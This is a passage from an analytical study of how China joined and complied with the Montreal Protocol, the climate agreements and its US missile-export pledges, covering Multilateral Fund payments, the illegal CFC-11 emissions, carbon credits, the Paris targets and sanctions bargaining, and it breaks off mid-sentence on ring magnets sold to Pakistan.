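The decisive meeting took place in London in June 1990, and China attended as one of 42 non-members. The *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), shows open bargaining to bring in the large developing countries. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million for the first three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, said that two of the countries still outside the protocol had over a third of the world's people. He said there could be "no meaningful Protocol" without incentives for such countries.

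The meeting adopted the London Amendment, which created the Multilateral Fund, at first on an interim basis. The amendment also strengthened the promise to transfer technology by requiring developed countries to pass on the best available substitutes. China's delegate said he would recommend that his government ratify the amended Protocol. India's delegate made a similar promise, after complaining that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries. China joined the Protocol and the London Amendment on the same day, 14 June 1991, so it was never bound by the version without the fund.

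### How the Fund pays

A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides how to spend the Fund's money, so the donors cannot set the terms alone. The Fund covers the extra costs of making a product without the banned chemical, which its rules call "agreed incremental costs".

For HFCs, the latest group of chemicals to come under the Protocol, a manufacturer of household refrigerators can normally receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram it stops using (Multilateral Fund, 2025). A plant that uses 100 tonnes a year could therefore claim about $1.4 million. Companies that produce the chemicals can also claim for lost profits when they close a plant, for dismantling it and for compensating the workers.

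To qualify for money from the Fund, a developing country must write a country programme. This commits its government to the Protocol, lists the policies and offices that will implement it, and provides for yearly reports. China's environmental agency began drafting one in 1991, under pressure from ministries and companies that wanted the grants. The State Council approved it in January 1993, and the Fund's committee approved it two months later.

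At first the Fund paid for one project at a time. Each Chinese factory wrote its own proposal, and the World Bank or one of three UN agencies managed the grant. In 1995 the Fund introduced sector plans, which cover an entire industry. The committee agrees on the total cost of a plan and releases the money year by year, provided the country has met its reduction target. China first used this approach for halons in 1998 and then for CFC production.

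The sector plans also let China hold auctions, in which halon producers bid the amount they would accept, per unit of damage to the ozone layer, to close a production line. The environmental agency accepted the lowest bids until that year's grant ran out. CFC producers received shrinking annual quotas, which they could sell to each other. Zhao and Ortolano find that individual projects had typically run late, while the halon and CFC plans finished on time.

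By the end of 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved $1.58 billion for China, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is about 35% of the $4.49 billion that the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports for all countries since 1991. This is in line with China's share of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals in 1997, when it accounted for 30% of consumption and 34% of production. The funding averages about $45 million a year, which hardly matters to the Chinese economy, but the Fund directs it to the companies that would otherwise have the most reason to resist the phase-out.

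### Missed targets and a growing agency

China's first years in the Protocol went badly. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above the target in its own country programme, and consumption was 65% above. These targets were voluntary, so missing them did not break the treaty. China's economy had grown about 12% a year in the first half of the 1990s, and refrigerators and foam were among its fastest-growing industries.

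The government also made mistakes. The environmental agency tried to run everything from Beijing and left out the local environmental bureaus that normally enforced its rules. It said it wanted to keep procedures simple, but some local officials suspected it wanted to control the Fund's money. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no grants, and many had never heard of the Fund or of the need to give up CFCs. Industrial ministries had reason to overstate their factories' use of the chemicals, because higher figures could bring larger grants.

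From 1997, local bureaus collected data, inspected factories and helped to manage projects. The Protocol's first binding limit for China froze CFCs in 1999 at their average level for 1995 to 1997. China met it, with consumption that year about 17% below the limit and production slightly below. It met the halon freeze in 1998, four years early. The earlier failure made these limits easier to meet, because 1996 was one of the years that set the baseline. Still, China did cut halons substantially, with production and consumption in 1999 both about 44% below the baseline.

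The environmental agency gained a great deal from this work. Several stronger ministries had wanted to lead it and argued that the agency had little experience of managing projects or dealing with international organisations. The State Council chose the agency, which then had strong reason to make the Protocol succeed. In 1998 it became a full ministry and took over some of the Foreign Ministry's authority in climate and biodiversity negotiations. By 1999 its ozone office employed more than 40 people, half of them temporary, while the whole agency had a staff of about 200. As in arms control, most of this capacity came after China had joined. But the ozone office also controlled grants and offered training and travel abroad, so its officials had a personal interest in China's continued compliance.

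### Methyl bromide

The same environmental agency could not persuade the rest of the government to ratify the next amendment, the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. It added methyl bromide, a pesticide that kills a wide range of pests and that Chinese farmers used heavily, to the list of controlled substances. The Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly feared that restricting it would harm crops. Developed countries had alternatives, but many worked only on particular crops or pests, and the government wanted to test them in Chinese soils and climates.

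China wanted money from the Fund to test the alternatives before it decided whether to ratify, but under the Fund's rules it could get nothing beyond two early training and research projects until it had ratified. Developing countries also had to freeze their use of methyl bromide in 2002 and cut it by 20% by 2005, so each year of delay left China less time to comply. It joined the Copenhagen Amendment in April 2003. The offer of money had won over the chemical and planning ministries within about four years, but it took more than a decade to overcome resistance from farming and tobacco interests, which had no ready substitute for methyl bromide.

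### The return of CFC-11

Developing countries were supposed to stop making CFCs by 2010, and China reported that it had. In May 2018 American and European scientists reported in the journal *Nature* that one CFC, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They calculated that emissions since 2013 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The new emissions seemed to come from East Asia. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), scientists later traced over half of them to China, and measurements pointed to the east of the country.

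Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-governmental organisation, had looked for the source by buying chemical samples from Chinese suppliers online. It found CFC-11 in the mixtures used to make rigid insulating foam, and estimated that China had emitted 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes of it a year from 2012 to 2017. The likely motive was price. From 2013 a later ozone rule required China to phase out HCFC-141b, the chemical that had replaced CFC-11 in foam, just as stricter building standards increased demand for insulation. This made HCFC-141b more expensive and breaking the earlier ban on CFC-11 profitable, and some manufacturers secretly went back to it.

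China's first response was hostile. In July 2018 its delegation told the Protocol's members that the EIA's report contained "baseless accusations" and relied on illegally collected evidence. It said investigators had followed up on 19 companies the EIA had named, found nothing at nine and were still looking into the rest. Japan warned that it might find it difficult to keep supporting the Fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing the chemical.

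By November China had changed its position. Inspectors had visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten of them. They had also found two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the chemical. The delegation admitted that China's system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak".

The government then tightened its controls by giving inspectors portable detectors, offering rewards to informers and running a second national campaign in 2019. It also had to close a legal gap by making clear that the ban on producing without a permit applied to chemicals China had already phased out. In 2024 it substantially increased the penalties. Measurements showed that emissions from eastern China had fallen, soon enough to avoid any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

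Yang, who attended some of the meetings, calls China's response swift and comprehensive. The fall in emissions supports this judgement better than the Chinese inspection reports do. Inspectors found only three small, hidden CFC-11 factories, which can hardly have supplied more than 10,000 tonnes a year. Most producers had probably stopped or moved before inspectors reached them. There is no evidence that the central government approved the production, so this was a failure of enforcement rather than a decision to cheat. But the production went on for about five years, and foreign scientists found it before China did. The Protocol's members never formally blamed or penalised China.

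### Kigali and the shrinking Fund

Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to reduce HFCs in stages. China accepted it on 17 June 2021, less than five years after its adoption and much sooner than it had accepted the previous three amendments. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2021) records that the amendment took effect for China three months later.

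China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after refusing to do so until there was a promise of money. But it accepted the Kigali Amendment more than three years before the Fund's committee agreed, in December 2024, on how much to pay for cutting HFCs. The risk to China was small because the Fund had been paying countries for three decades and governments had already listed the kinds of cost it would cover.

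China's obligations also start small. Under a national plan from April 2025, it will cut its production and use of HFCs by 10% by 2029. Climate Cooperation China's *China releases 2025–2030 national plan for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol* adds that China will cut the older HCFCs by 97.5% by 2030. Worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

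HFC-23 is a harder problem. Factories that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce this gas as waste, and a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some factories once made extra HFC-23 to earn carbon credits for destroying it. Since 2022 scientists have again detected more of the gas than countries' reports can explain. Yang says suspicion has fallen on China, as the largest producer of the chemicals the Protocol controls, but describes the illegal emissions only as potential. China has promised to monitor HFC-23 automatically, and the Fund has asked it to study the economics of converting the gas into other chemicals.

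In November 2026 the Protocol's members met in Kigali and again discussed the gap between reported and measured emissions. They encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, although the Multilateral Fund had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects that July (*Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). For now, another CFC-11 case could easily go unnoticed in a region with few instruments.

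The same meeting set the Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, with only $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier years. The Protocol's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The budget is little more than half of the lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. In the 1990s, Chinese officials had pushed for early cuts partly because they expected rich countries to lose interest and stop paying.

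### Could the bargain work elsewhere?

Pfluger argues that other environmental agreements cannot copy the Protocol. In his view, China and India joined because side payments and the threat of trade sanctions together outweighed all other considerations, and that combination depended on unusual conditions. Companies could replace one group of chemicals with another at modest cost, and consumers did not care what cooled their refrigerators. Every country eventually had to reach zero, so countries did not have to divide up a permanent allowance. The science was also less disputed than that of climate change.

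The threat to China's trade was not enough by itself, since the trade restrictions in Article 4 were in the text from 1987 and China still stayed out until the Fund existed. It is harder to tell whether money alone would have been enough. The Ministry of Light Industry based its case for joining on refrigerator exports, and that case would have been much weaker without Article 4. Comparing China with India doesn't answer the question, because both faced the same offer and the same threat, and both joined. But the combination worked on two very different governments. Chinese officials saw a chance to modernise industry, while Indian officials feared foreign control and had little support for the Protocol at home.

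Pfluger may exaggerate how easy the switch was. He wrote in 2010, the year of the CFC deadline, and the CFC-11 case later showed that companies would switch back when the substitute became expensive. A one-time side payment for converting a factory does not remove the temptation to cheat afterwards.

The Kigali Amendment applied the Montreal Protocol's combination of payments and later deadlines to greenhouse gases. It did so within the same treaty, for many of the same companies and through the existing Fund. The method has spread to related chemicals, but that falls far short of showing that it would work for coal or oil.

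At the London meeting in 1990, a country that expected to be a major contributor supported the Fund on the understanding that it would set no precedent for other negotiations, where conditions "might well be different". Talks on a climate convention were about to begin, and replacing fossil fuels would cost far more than replacing the gas in refrigerators.

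## Climate agreements: from developing-country exemption to national targets

The 1992 climate convention borrowed from the ozone agreements the idea that poorer countries should do less and richer ones should pay. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which gave China later deadlines, the convention gave it no deadlines at all. China ratified the convention within seven months and set its own targets only later. It promised in 2009 to emit less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, in 2014 to stop its emissions rising, and in 2025 to cut them.

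### Joining without a limit

Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (United Nations, 1992), countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and developed countries should take the lead. Industrialised countries, listed in Annex I, commit to limiting their emissions. The richer ones, also listed in Annex II, must pay developing countries the "agreed full costs" of reporting their emissions and the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures to reduce them. China is on neither list, so it is a non-Annex I party.

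Under Article 4, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries deliver money and technology. China could therefore answer criticism of its emissions by pointing to money that developed countries had not paid. The convention also has no rule for moving a country between lists as it grows richer. Members can change the lists only with the consent of the country concerned, so China would have to agree before becoming an Annex I or Annex II party.

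The exemption was reasonable at the time, since the average Chinese person emitted less than a seventh as much carbon dioxide as the average American. Premier Li Peng went to the Rio summit in June 1992, where China signed the convention. The legal scholars Cai and Voigts report that many observers in rich countries found his speech there contradictory, because China seemed to want to lead on the environment without limiting its own development.

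The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries and none for China. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. China approved it the next year. Joining did not require China to limit its emissions, but this exemption helped to keep out the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

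China negotiated alongside the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries. Dialogue Earth notes that the group was varied, with oil exporters and small Latin American and Asian countries alongside the major developing ones. Its members agreed that rich countries bore the historical responsibility for climate change, and this shared position protected China even as its emissions rose sharply. Around 2006 China overtook the United States as the largest emitter, but its treaty status stayed the same.

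### Income from carbon credits

China's exemption also allowed it to earn income under the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism gave projects in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions they avoided, or the equivalent in other gases. Industrialised countries and their companies could buy the credits and count them towards their own limits. Only countries without a binding limit could host these projects.

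China became the largest seller of carbon credits under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). China Chemical Reporter's *China Trades 80% of the Global Issued CERs* (2009) puts China's share of credits issued in 2008 at 53.8%, or 74.2 million tonnes. By 2011 China hosted about 45% of the world's CDM projects, and its projects accounted for 63% of annual credits.

The most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant factories. A factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned. Hui (2015) counts eleven such projects in China. The Chinese government took 65% of their revenue. Carbon Market Watch's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) estimated that this tax would bring in more than $1.7 billion by 2012, which implies total sales of about $2.6 billion. It also estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 produced in the world would have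 cost only about $60 million a year. These are a campaign group's figures, but if they are roughly right, the tax earned China more than the $1.58 billion the Multilateral Fund had approved for it by the end of 2025.

Many of the credits did not represent real cuts. CDC Climat Research's *10 lessons from 10 years of CDM* found strong evidence that HFC-23 projects gave factories an incentive to change their behaviour to earn more, and raised doubts about some large renewable projects in China and India. If a developer would have built a wind farm anyway, the buyer of its credits can emit more with no matching cut elsewhere. The research review *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) reports that only 16% of the credits studied represented real reductions. HFC-23 projects did best, at 68%, while the effect of wind projects was statistically indistinguishable from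 zero.

The credits cannot explain why China joined Kyoto, because it approved the protocol three years before the mechanism issued any. They did give Chinese companies and the Chinese treasury a reason to defend developing-country status. But this reason weakened before the Paris talks, because credit prices collapsed in 2012 and the European Union barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market the next year.

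### The dispute at Copenhagen

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to decide what would follow Kyoto's first round of limits, which ended in 2012. A few weeks earlier China had announced its first emissions target, a 40 to 45% cut in carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output) between 2005 and 2020. Such a target does not cap emissions. If an economy triples in size while its carbon intensity falls by 45%, its emissions still grow by 65%.

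The United States wanted other countries to be able to check whether China was keeping its promise. China replied that outsiders could verify projects they paid for, but not cuts that China made at its own expense. The Americans had grounds for concern, because China had submitted only one emissions inventory, for 1994. Industrialised countries had to submit one every year, as UNFCCC's *The Convention* explains.

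China denied that it had any international duty to cut emissions, and a formal review of its target could have made a voluntary promise look like an obligation. A general objection to foreign scrutiny does not explain its position, because it had already admitted inspectors to its chemical plants for more than a decade under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applied the same rules to every member.

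On the last evening of the Copenhagen conference, President Obama joined a meeting between Premier Wen Jiabao and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and they agreed on a compromise. Developing countries would measure their own actions and report every two years. Other countries could then hold "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. The full conference took note of the resulting Copenhagen Accord but did not adopt it, because several governments objected.

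Ed Miliband, then Britain's climate secretary, wrote afterwards that China had also vetoed two goals for 2050: halving global emissions and cutting those of developed countries by 80%. Although the second goal did not apply to China, the two together would have implied a limit for developing countries. If each group had started with half of the world's emissions, for example, developing countries would have had to cut theirs by 20%.

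### What changed before Paris

In 2011 governments decided to negotiate a new climate agreement that would apply to all countries. China still wanted it to preserve the distinction between developed and developing countries, a demand that the Foreign Policy Centre's *China sticks to red line in global climate talks* describes as a "red line" at the 2013 conference in Warsaw. That conference invited countries to prepare "contributions", a weaker word than the "commitments" that many rich countries wanted.

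In November 2014 Xi Jinping and Obama announced their national targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28% from 2005 levels by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The two presidents also qualified the principle of differentiated responsibilities with the words "in light of different national circumstances". The Paris Agreement included that phrase a year later, and the two countries joined the agreement on the same day in September 2016.

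Every party to the Paris Agreement must submit a new national target, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. It must also take measures at home towards the target, but missing the target does not break the treaty. Developed countries should set absolute limits on their emissions, while the agreement only encourages developing countries to move towards such limits over time. Countries also report every two years, and outside experts review the reports in a "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" way. China thus accepted formal review, which it had resisted in 2009.

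The Paris Agreement let countries choose their own targets and set no penalty for missing them. This made agreement possible, because China could not have known in 2015 exactly when its emissions would peak and would hardly have accepted a penalty for guessing wrong. However, the Copenhagen Accord had also let countries choose their own targets, so this freedom cannot explain why China offered a peak in emissions in 2014 when it had offered only a slower rise in 2009.

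Air pollution is a better explanation for the timing. In January 2013 fine particles in Beijing's air reached more than 25 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline. That September the government issued a national plan that ordered the provinces around the capital to burn less coal, and China's coal use levelled off for several years. The levelling-off made a peak in carbon dioxide emissions look achievable, and the pollution gave the leadership a domestic reason to restrain coal. But clean air does not always require lower carbon emissions. Power stations can filter out soot and sulphur and still release carbon dioxide, and China later expanded its coal-to-chemicals industry, one of the main sources of growth in its emissions.

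China's solar industry also changed between the Copenhagen and Paris conferences. In 2009 it exported almost all the panels it made, but by 2015 China had more solar capacity than any other country. Cheaper panels reduced the cost of bringing China's emissions to a peak, and Chinese manufacturers stood to gain larger markets from an agreement that committed every country to cleaner energy. Batteries were less important then, because electric cars were still a tiny part of the car market. The battery industry's later growth helps explain the targets China set after Paris.

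The talks with the United States probably mattered most for how obligations were divided between rich and developing countries. A joint announcement let China take on a target as the equal of the United States, without appearing to abandon other developing countries or yield to pressure from rich ones. China chose a peak date that many Chinese experts already thought likely, so the announcement did not by itself make China willing to limit emissions.

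These causes reinforced each other, and the evidence for them comes mostly from timing. Most likely, pollution and cheaper technology made a peak in emissions affordable, the treaty's form made it safe to promise one, and American diplomacy helped settle the promise's timing and wording. China stayed in the agreement after the United States left, which supports giving American diplomacy the smaller role.

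### Targets and results

China has done well on targets for building things and worse on carbon intensity. The table takes its pledges from Carbon Brief's *What does China’s new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action?* (2025) and its results from Climate Action Tracker's *China* (2026). Climate Action Tracker is a group of research institutes that rates national climate policies. The 18% target comes from a domestic five-year plan, and the 2020 result is the Chinese government's own figure.

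| Target | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 | 2020 | Met: 48.4% |
| Carbon intensity down 18% in five years | 2025 | Missed |
| Carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005 | 2030 | Behind schedule |
| Wind and solar capacity above 1,200 gigawatts | 2030 | Met in 2024 |
| Forest stock 6 billion cubic metres above 2005 | 2030 | Met in 2024 |
| About 25% of energy from non-fossil sources | 2030 | Within reach |
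| Peak in carbon dioxide emissions | Before 2030 | Perhaps already reached |

Carbon intensity fell by 5.0% in 2025, according to official data in China News Service's *从承诺到行动* (2026). This was faster than the 3.9% a year that the 18% target required, but it came too late to make up for earlier years, when energy use grew quickly. The next five-year plan set an easier target of 17%. Meeting both targets would have left China's carbon intensity in 2030 only about 65% below the 2005 level. Since China missed the first, it must beat the second to keep its Paris pledge. Climate Action Tracker expects it to do so if renewable energy grows fast enough.

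In September 2025 Xi announced the first Chinese target that requires emissions to fall. By 2035 China will cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7 to 10% from their peak, "striving to do better", according to Xinhua's *Xi announces China's 2035 Nationally Determined Contributions to beef up climate response* (2025). Over 30% of its energy will come from non-fossil sources, and it will aim for 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

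The emissions target has no base year, so if emissions keep rising until 2030, the level China may emit in 2035 rises too. The target is also modest. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst who tracks China's emissions, says in Scientific American's *Can China’s Emissions Plan Change the World’s Climate Future?* that a cut of less than 20% is inconsistent with limiting warming to 2°C, and one of less than 30% is inconsistent with 1.5°C. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University had called a 30% cut "extreme" and too ambitious to achieve. China is already adding capacity faster than its capacity target requires. With 2,013 gigawatts in place by September 2026, it needs to add about 170 a year, compared with a record 430 in 2025.

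Chinese officials tend to promise only what they are sure they can deliver. Wang Zhongying, who heads a government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief that the country's targets are a "bottom line". Such targets are weak evidence of how much China is willing to sacrifice, since it would reach many of them anyway.

China's emissions may already have peaked. Myllyvirta (2026) estimates in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that carbon dioxide emissions fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 0.5% over the first nine months, compared with a year earlier. They have been flat or falling since March 2024. Part of the recent drop came from a slump in construction and from the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which raised fuel prices and cut oil use. But solar, wind and nuclear power together grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand in the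 third quarter, and electric vehicles made up 67% of car sales in September.

Climate Action Tracker puts China's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 15.6 billion tonnes and the 2035 target at about 14.4 billion. It projects 2035 emissions of between 12.0 and 14.9 billion tonnes under current policies, so China might miss the target or beat it easily. Coal is the main uncertainty, because companies had another 291 gigawatts of coal power in the pipeline at the end of 2025.

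### Aid without an obligation

China has defended its exemption from paying other countries even more firmly than its exemption from cutting emissions. Under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, reproduced in Lewik's *Financial resources to assist developing country parties*, developed countries "shall" provide money, while others are only "encouraged" to do so voluntarily.

China does give money on these terms. In 2015 Xi promised 20 billion yuan, then about $3.1 billion, to help other developing countries with climate change. At the 2024 climate conference Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China had "provided and mobilised" 177 billion yuan (about $26.5 billion) since 2016, or roughly $3 billion a year. In Carbon Brief's *What China wants from the COP31 climate talks* (2026), Kate Logan of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes that China has published no new total since then.

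*Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives a much larger figure of $132 billion for 2025 alone. This figure covers clean technology and investment that China sent to developing countries, and it almost equals all the climate finance from developed countries. But it includes commercial business, so it is not comparable to aid. A country that buys Chinese solar panels gets cheaper clean energy, but it still has to pay for the panels.

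Voluntary aid lets China choose the recipients, the amounts and what it discloses. An obligation to provide climate finance would limit that choice and put China on the side of the donors, against countries whose support it values. The argument that the world's second-largest economy should pay is hard to dismiss, and China avoids debating it. At the start of the 2026 conference, BASIC, a negotiating group of Brazil, South Africa, India and China, argued that a new programme on climate finance should focus on developed countries, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026*.

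### After the American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, and China stayed in. In September 2020, while that withdrawal was still pending, Xi promised that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. The second US withdrawal began in January 2025 and took effect a year later. Trump has also decided to leave the 1992 climate convention.

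China still set an absolute target for 2035 after the second US withdrawal, but the withdrawal did not cause that step. China had already agreed with the Biden administration in 2023 that both countries' 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, and Ding repeated this a year later.

American withdrawal may instead have helped keep the target low. Li Shuo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, attributes the modest target partly to weakening global momentum, geopolitical turmoil and China's slowing economy. Beijing also had less prestige to gain from a higher target when there was no American one to match.

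China kept a low profile at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Diplomats told Reuters that it sided with developing countries on money and resisted specific targets for phasing out fossil fuels. It pushed harder on trade, because American tariffs and European rules restrict its exports of clean technology. China had decided not to host the 2028 conference. Hosting would have brought pressure to cut emissions further, which groups linked to the coal industry oppose, and to give more aid.

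COP31 ended without its main agreement after the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for insisting on language that many developing countries would not accept (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). China's delegation expressed "deep disappointment" but urged countries to keep faith in the process (Global Times, *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal*, 2026). The draft left out what China did not want, so Beijing could defend multilateral cooperation without conceding anything.

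The American exit has made China more prominent in the climate talks but has not visibly changed which obligations it accepts. It still sets its own targets, refuses any duty to pay and calls itself a developing country. China has cited America's failure to ratify the nuclear test ban as a reason not to ratify it either, but it has never suggested leaving the Paris Agreement. The test ban would prohibit tests that China's weapons designers may want to conduct, while under the Paris Agreement it pursues targets it chooses itself and benefits from added demand for its factories' products.

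## Missile and nuclear export pledges under US sanctions and rewards

China announces its climate targets to all governments, but it made its main promises about missile exports, and several about nuclear exports, to the United States alone. It usually got something in return. Between 1987 and 2002, the two governments went through much the same sequence several times. American intelligence detected a sale, and China denied it. The United States imposed or threatened sanctions, China gave an assurance, and the United States lifted the sanctions or offered a benefit. The two sides then found that they disagreed about what China had promised. Medeiros draws this as a loop in which China reads each promise narrowly and exports again.

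### Silkworms and satellites

In late 1986 China began supplying Iran, then at war with Iraq, with Silkworm anti-ship missiles. No agreement forbade the sale, but the missiles threatened oil tankers under US Navy protection in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987 one hit a tanker flying the American flag, and the Reagan administration stopped relaxing its controls on high-technology exports to China. Chinese officials denied selling Iran any Silkworms. Foreign Minister Wu Xueqian denied this even after an American diplomat showed him satellite photographs of the missiles and a ship at a Chinese port, and of the same ship unloading in Iran. China had been sending arms through North Korea and Syria, so it could say it had no direct arms trade with Iran.

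In March 1988 Wu said publicly in Washington that China had taken "strict measures" to keep Silkworms from reaching Iran. The United States lifted its sanctions. China had made its first promise about missile exports without admitting to the exports that had prompted it.

That same month American officials learned that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres. The sale reportedly earned a company owned by the Chinese army close to $3 billion. In September the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced that Deng Xiaoping had privately promised to sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. Carlucci said he was "fully satisfied", but he had not established which missiles counted as intermediate-range. He told Deng that the United States was ready to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, at $15 million to $30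 million a launch. The Americans hoped this income would replace China's earnings from missile sales.

Chinese companies were already marketing two shorter-range missiles, the M-9 and the M-11. Syria had made a down payment on the M-9, which could fly 600 kilometres, and Pakistan wanted the M-11.

### The MTCR threshold

The United States and its main allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Under its voluntary guidelines, members should refuse nearly all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. An annex lists the components, materials and production equipment that members should also control.

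A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so its range and payload have to be considered together. China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, 10 kilometres under the 300-kilometre limit. With a 500-kilogram warhead, it could fly beyond that limit. The United States judged the missile by this capability, while China at first relied on the advertised figures.

The M-7, which Chinese engineers had converted from an anti-aircraft missile, had a range of only 180 kilometres. It fell outside the MTCR on either reading, so China could promise to follow the guidelines and still sell it.

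China also helped Iran make parts of the M-7. It reportedly supplied computer-controlled machine tools, special steel, test equipment, and the gyroscopes and accelerometers that keep a missile on course. Iran could also use much of this equipment for longer-range missiles. The annex is meant to prevent such sales, but in 1995 Chinese officials told the Americans for the first time that their promise to follow the "guidelines and parameters" did not include the annex. Under that interpretation, China could keep its word while selling Iran equipment to build missiles that China had promised not to export.

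### Closing one gap at a time

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions blocking exports of satellites and supercomputers to China over its transfer of M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. China was still trying to escape its isolation after Tiananmen, and in November it received Secretary of State James Baker, the first senior American official to visit publicly since the killings. Baker announced that China intended to follow the MTCR guidelines and that this covered both the M-9 and the M-11, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that China "may consider" following them.

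Washington asked China to put the promise in writing, and President George H. W. Bush had to raise it personally with Premier Li Peng. China sent the letter in February 1992, and the United States waived the sanctions on 23 March, according to Kan (2005) in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. Baker later acknowledged that the two sides had never agreed the promise covered the M-11 missile.

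China cancelled the M-9 sale to Syria. But Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, later testified that China had delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992. The CIA believed that China had sent whole missiles, but the State Department said the evidence proved only a transfer of components, and in August 1993 it imposed the lighter sanctions that applied to components. A Senate committee later accused the Clinton administration of using "bureaucratic maneuvers" to avoid a finding that would have triggered the heavier sanctions.

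In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. This settled the argument over the M-11's advertised range, and the United States waived the 1993 sanctions. The promise was slightly stricter than the MTCR, which allows rare exceptions.

Chinese companies then switched to selling the means of making missiles. They helped Pakistan build a factory, reportedly from 1995, that could produce its own version of the M-11. By 2000 they were also helping with the Shaheen-2, a medium-range missile well above the MTCR threshold.

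Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, reports that on 21 November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It defined these by the Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds, a payload of at least 500 kg and a range of at least 300 km. It also promised to publish a list of missile-related goods that required an export licence. Less than an hour later, the State Department said it would resume processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, which it had stopped doing in February. It also waived sanctions on China for past help to Pakistan and Iran. The United States sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers, but they lost little because they were already under sanctions.

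In early 2001, within months of this promise, a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan. China denied the report and argued that its promise did not apply to contracts signed before November 2000. The United States imposed sanctions on the company that September and again stopped issuing satellite-launch licences.

China published its control list in August 2002, two months before a summit between Presidents Jiang Zemin and George W. Bush. Kan describes the list as modelled on the MTCR's, so it largely ended the dispute over which goods China had agreed to control. The United States then complained about enforcement instead. In May 2003 it banned imports from NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, for supplying Iran with missile technology after the new rules came out.

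By October 2005 the Bush administration had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies or individuals 14 times, but never on the Chinese government. It was careful about the cost to American trade. In September 2003 it waived a ban that could have affected $12 billion of imports from other Chinese state producers, according to the 2004 edition of Kan's report.

### Magnets for Pakistan

The United States had a stronger basis for objecting to China's nuclear exports than to its missile exports, because China had joined the NPT and its declared policy since 1984 had been to sell only to buyers who accepted IAEA safeguards. But China's internal rules covered only major nuclear items. Between late 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese state-owned company sold 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. The magnets were custom-made for enrichment centrifuges. International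 control lists included the bearing that contains such magnets but not the magnets themselves.

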